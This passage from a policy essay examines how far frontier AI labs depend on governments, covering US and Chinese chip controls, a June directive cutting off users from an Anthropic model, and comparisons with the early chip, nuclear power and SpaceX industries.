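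Scarcity makes Chinese labs more dependent on their own government, but more for chips than for money. A lab that can't buy from Nvidia has to turn to Huawei and a few other domestic makers, and officials have tied cheap electricity to the use of Chinese chips. The Chinese government has also told companies to avoid some Nvidia products that the US allows. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia's H200 chips, so DeepSeek may need approval from both the US and Chinese governments to buy them.

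American controls have made computing more expensive and more political for Chinese labs, but they haven't made the state the labs' only backer. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after trying Huawei's. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and a year later Zhipu still raised money from public investors in Hong Kong.

### Can producer states decide who uses frontier models?

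Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the United States and China have the legal authority to control which foreign countries get frontier models, and have proved willing to use it. The June directive strongly supports part of this argument. Within hours of an American official signing a letter, users in allied countries lost access, with no warning and usually no contractual remedy. Until then, some governments had treated such a cut-off as a theoretical risk.

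The legal power is less certain than they suggest, since no court is known to have ruled on the directive. The government's willingness to use it is also uncertain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, capped most other countries' imports, and placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. As of July 2026, the export office had not added anyone to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global.

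The June directive did not distinguish between countries, so it treated Britain the same as Russia. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive was a response to a security problem, perhaps a disproportionate one, and not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right about the motive, but the motive makes little difference to a hospital whose software stopped working. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

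There is even less evidence for China. Woodward and Rogoyski say that Beijing could restrict its labs' future models, but they give no case of it cutting off foreign users. So the directive shows that one state can interrupt access to a model, but not yet that two states can choose which countries have it. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalising from a single case and reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it, a view that Kessler's remark about tools supports.

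Lost exports make a long ban expensive for the country that imposes it. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and every interruption gives foreign buyers a reason to switch suppliers. But they can't switch quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to escape American clouds usually fills it with American chips. The ban may therefore start to reduce sales only years after the official who imposed it has left office.

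A ban on one company loses force sooner when customers can switch to rival suppliers. In June a customer could move to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which did most of the same work. A ban on every American lab would have hurt users far more, but the government would then have had to confront the whole industry and its customers at once.

Published weights are the hardest limit to overcome for laws that require government permission, because nobody can recall them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only sixteen days after the controls on Fable 5 ended. When reports spread in July that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association writing for 179 start-up founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for a restriction, which would protect their sales from cheap competitors regardless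 of its effect on security.

The US government could partly enforce such a restriction, because few people can run a model this large themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so most users reach it through a hosting company, and a government can order that company to keep records or refuse customers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise other countries to store the weights and own enough chips to run them. They estimate that such a system for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many states can afford that, but the stored model would be older than the latest ones.

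## What earlier costly technologies show

American chip makers, nuclear power companies and SpaceX all relied on the US government at first, and each later needed it less in at least one respect. Chip makers found other customers as prices fell. Congress changed the law on nuclear power before there was a market for it. SpaceX built a rocket with help from government contracts, then used it to launch a service that now brings in most of the company's revenue. Comparing the three helps separate the effects of cost, demand and law, which are all changing at once in AI.

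### How chip makers outgrew the military

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors on one piece of silicon. The first chips cost much more than the separate parts they replaced, but they were lighter, and designers of missiles and spacecraft were willing to pay for that. The largest early orders were for the guidance computer of the Air Force's Minuteman II missile and the computer aboard the Apollo spacecraft. History of Computer Communications reproduces the economist Richard Nelson's yearly figures for total and government purchases, and the difference between the two is what other buyers purchased.

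| Year | All chips shipped | Bought by the US government | Bought by others | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | none | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | $1 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | $22 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | $130 million | 43% |
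| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

The government bought more chips every year, but its share fell because other buyers' purchases grew faster. FedTech (2018) cites a documentary's claim that NASA alone was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s. That could be true of 1964 but not of 1966, when all federal agencies together bought 53%.

Civilian customers began buying chips after prices fell. The writer Fred Kaplan, quoted in FedTech, puts the price of a chip at $32 in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971, a fall of about 28% a year. Many early chips were faulty, and manufacturers learned to waste fewer by making more. Government orders paid for much of that production.

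Suppose a computer maker could replace a $32 chip with $10 of separate parts. Only a buyer who badly needed to save weight would choose the chip. If the chip's price fell at Kaplan's rate, it would cost less than the parts within four years, and the computer maker would switch to it without a subsidy. The civilian buyers were mostly makers of computers, calculators and instruments, according to FAB's *The Pentagon's Chip*.

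The government also encouraged companies to spend their own money on research. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of which companies funded themselves. Noyce ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, one of the main suppliers, so he knew the business well but was not neutral.

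If the government had stopped buying in 1964, chip makers would have lost $35 million of their $41 million in sales. Civilian purchases did not pass $35 million until 1966, and might have taken longer without the price cuts that government orders helped bring about. In 1968 the loss would have been $115 million, but civilian purchases were growing by $67 million a year, and at that rate the industry could have replaced its largest customer in about two years. Chip makers had never needed a licence to make chips or sell them at home, so the main power the government kept over them was its control of exports.

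Noyce left Fairchild in 1968 and co-founded Intel. In 1987, under pressure from Japanese competitors, Intel and other American chip makers formed a research consortium called Sematech, and the Pentagon paid about half its costs. In 2025 the government took a stake in Intel. Computing had kept getting cheaper, but the cost of a leading chip factory had risen to more than $10 billion, and Intel had fallen behind TSMC. Civilian demand ended the industry's reliance on military buyers, but it did not ensure that every company could pay for its next factory.

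### What the law opened to nuclear companies

A company that wanted to build a nuclear reactor in 1946 first needed a change in the law. The Atomic Energy Act of that year moved the wartime bomb programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and made the core of the technology a government monopoly. As *Nuclear Power* explains, the government owned all special nuclear material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb), including any that anyone produced later.

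The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, also provides for a programme to control scientific and technical information. According to EBSCO, much of what the AEC knew was classified, so private industry could not use it. Companies could not overcome either restriction by spending more money.

Congress replaced the law in 1954. The new act let private companies own nuclear facilities, use fissionable material and hold more patents, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, though the AEC kept legal title to the material until Congress changed the rule in 1964. *Atomic Energy Acts* attributes the new law partly to the Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which made strict secrecy seem pointless, and partly to Republicans who had always favoured private ownership. Nobody was running a commercial reactor yet, so the change was not a response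 to cheaper reactors.

The new law also made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. NRC's *Our History* describes how difficult it was to protect the public without holding back a young industry. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974.

Companies could now legally build reactors but still could not insure them adequately. Private insurers offered about $60 million of cover per plant. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Reactor makers and electricity companies told Congress that they would not risk their businesses on those terms.

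The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added up to $500 million of government cover for each nuclear accident to the $60 million available from private insurers, and limited total liability to the combined $560 million. The table shows who would have paid under the original terms.

| Damage from one accident | Private insurers | Government | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | none | none |
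| $500 million | $60 million | $440 million | none |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $500 million | $6.44 billion |

In the worst case, the victims would have borne most of the loss unless Congress approved more money for them. The companies therefore relied on the state for money and for a law that limited what anyone could claim from them.

US nuclear reactor owners later stopped needing government money to cover accidents. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's $500 million with payments that all reactor owners would share after an accident. By 1982 the industry had grown large enough for owners and their insurers to cover the whole $560 million liability limit. Federal law still limits liability, although Congress has since raised the amount, and nobody can run a reactor without a federal licence.

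Cost, as well as risk and law, made the nuclear industry dependent on the government. Companies still needed help after Congress loosened the 1946 law in 1954. The Energy Department guaranteed about $12 billion of loans for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024. The owners could already buy their own fuel and had protection against accident claims, but the reactors were so expensive that the owners also wanted help with borrowing.

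### How SpaceX became hard for the government to replace

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, faced no legal monopoly, but it had very little money for a rocket company. In 2006 NASA agreed to contribute $278 million, later raised to $396 million, towards a rocket and capsule that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA paid as SpaceX met agreed milestones. By December 2008 SpaceX's first rocket had failed three times and succeeded once, and the company was close to bankruptcy. That month NASA ordered twelve cargo flights for $1.6 billion.

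NASA bought a delivery service from SpaceX, which owned the rocket, the Falcon 9, and so could also sell launches to others. SpaceX learned to land and reuse the first stage, which made launches cheaper, and then used the rocket to launch its own satellites for Starlink, an internet service that began serving customers in 2020.

SpaceX published no accounts as a private company, so the government's exact share of its early revenue is unknown. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives revenue for the last three years, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) gives the government's share.

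| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $10.4 billion | $14.0 billion | $18.7 billion |
| US government's share | 25.2% | 24.2% | 20.9% |
| From the US government | $2.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| From everyone else | $7.8 billion | $10.6 billion | $14.8 billion |

As with chips, the government spent more each year while its share fell. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that these totals include Musk's AI company xAI and the social network X, which joined SpaceX in February 2026. The two businesses brought in $3.2 billion in 2025, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). If almost none of that came from the government, the government provided about 25% of the revenue of the older space and satellite business.

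Starlink's division earned $11.4 billion in revenue in 2025, 61% of SpaceX's total, and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The division that launches rockets for customers lost $657 million, mainly because it was paying for Starship, a much larger rocket. SpaceX could therefore lose its government contracts and still have a large business, though some of Starlink's revenue also comes from governments. In the second quarter of 2026, the company won more than $6 billion in new multi-year American contracts for Starshield, its satellite network for governments (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

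The government would find it harder to do without SpaceX. Washington Technology reports that in 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national-security launch programme and all five American cargo and crew flights to the space station. SpaceX, which needed NASA's order to survive in 2008, now warns investors that it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts.

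SpaceX has become less dependent on the government for money, but it needs the government's permission for more things. It cannot launch without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or sell satellite internet in America without permission from the Federal Communications Commission. After several failed Starship tests, the FAA required an investigation and would not allow the next flight until it was satisfied about public safety. SpaceX now plans to put up to a million satellites in orbit for computing, which will need many more approvals than its early cargo flights did.

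### How far the comparison with AI holds

All three histories are American, and all three technologies survived. A broader sample would include failures such as Boeing's supersonic airliner, which the company abandoned in 1971 after Congress stopped funding it. Within this limited sample, the histories differ in what changed first and what kind of dependence remained.

| | What changed first | What the companies stopped needing | What they still needed |
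|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Price | Military buyers | Export permission, and for some companies public money again |
| Nuclear power | Law | State-owned fuel and secret information, then public accident cover | Licences, a limit on liability and sometimes loan guarantees |
| SpaceX | A working rocket, which NASA helped to fund | Government contracts as its main income | Launch and radio licences |

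Public money paid for much of the university research on neural networks, but donors and private investors funded the frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic, and no government was ever their main customer. A lab that earns little of its revenue from governments may therefore still depend on its sponsors. The closest equivalents to the Air Force in 1962 are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic and sell its models.

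Google and Amazon may be harder to outgrow than earlier sponsors were, because they can follow Anthropic into any new market it finds. The Air Force did not make calculators and NASA did not sell internet access, so neither competed with the companies it supported when civilian markets appeared.

The history of chips also supports two different forecasts for AI. The price of a given AI capability keeps falling, as chip prices have, and this should bring in more customers. A frontier lab faces this trend together with the rising cost of its models, which resembles the rising cost of leading chip factories. In the 1960s falling chip prices mattered more, but sixty years later only a few companies can afford the most advanced factories.

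Starlink had made SpaceX much less reliant on NASA, but its profits could not pay for a frontier AI lab. SpaceX's accounts, with xAI included in every year, show that capital spending on AI rose from $463 million in 2023 to $12.7 billion in 2025, compared with $8.0 billion for rockets and satellites together in 2025. Starlink's operating profit that year would have covered about a third of the AI spending and was smaller than the AI division's operating loss of $6.4 billion. The combined company raised $26.4 billion from investors and lenders in 2025.

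Renting out chips has since helped SpaceX. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that one customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That is close to the US government's share for all of 2025.

AI labs also have less time to profit from an advance than SpaceX had with reusable rockets. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and claims that this gave it at least a ten-year lead. The claim is about right, since Blue Origin, its closest American rival, first landed a booster from an orbital launch in November 2025. In those ten years SpaceX built Starlink using launches that competitors could not match on price. A frontier lab's lead over open-weight models is about four months. Rockets are hard to copy because a rival has to build and test its own, but SpaceX warns that competitors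 may copy its AI through distillation.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel for legal permission, but a government could not easily repeat the 1946 Act. When Congress reserved nuclear technology to the federal government, the government already owned the factories, the fuel and the secrets. Governments today own few frontier AI chips and, as far as anyone knows, no frontier model. A modern version of the Act would have to take chips and models from private companies or control how those companies used them.

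The insurance problem has no clear parallel in AI yet. Without Price-Anderson, the risk of huge claims might have stopped reactor builders, but it has not stopped labs from releasing models with dangerous hacking skills, even though they have no similar public cover. That could change if, after a serious accident, insurers or courts made labs pay much more for the risks they create, and a lab with plenty of cash might then need the government's help for the first time.

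SpaceX's position also depends on the government having few alternatives. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk said SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The White House told NASA and the Pentagon to list their SpaceX contracts for review but cancelled none, according to Space Odyssey Hub. Less than nine months later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

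The two disputes had different causes, and Musk's personal relationship with Trump may explain part of the difference. But the Pentagon could turn to other labs when it broke with Anthropic, while it had no comparable substitute for SpaceX, which launched 11 of its 12 missions. To gain SpaceX's kind of power over the government, a lab would need models that could do something important that no rival's could, and it would have to keep that advantage for years.
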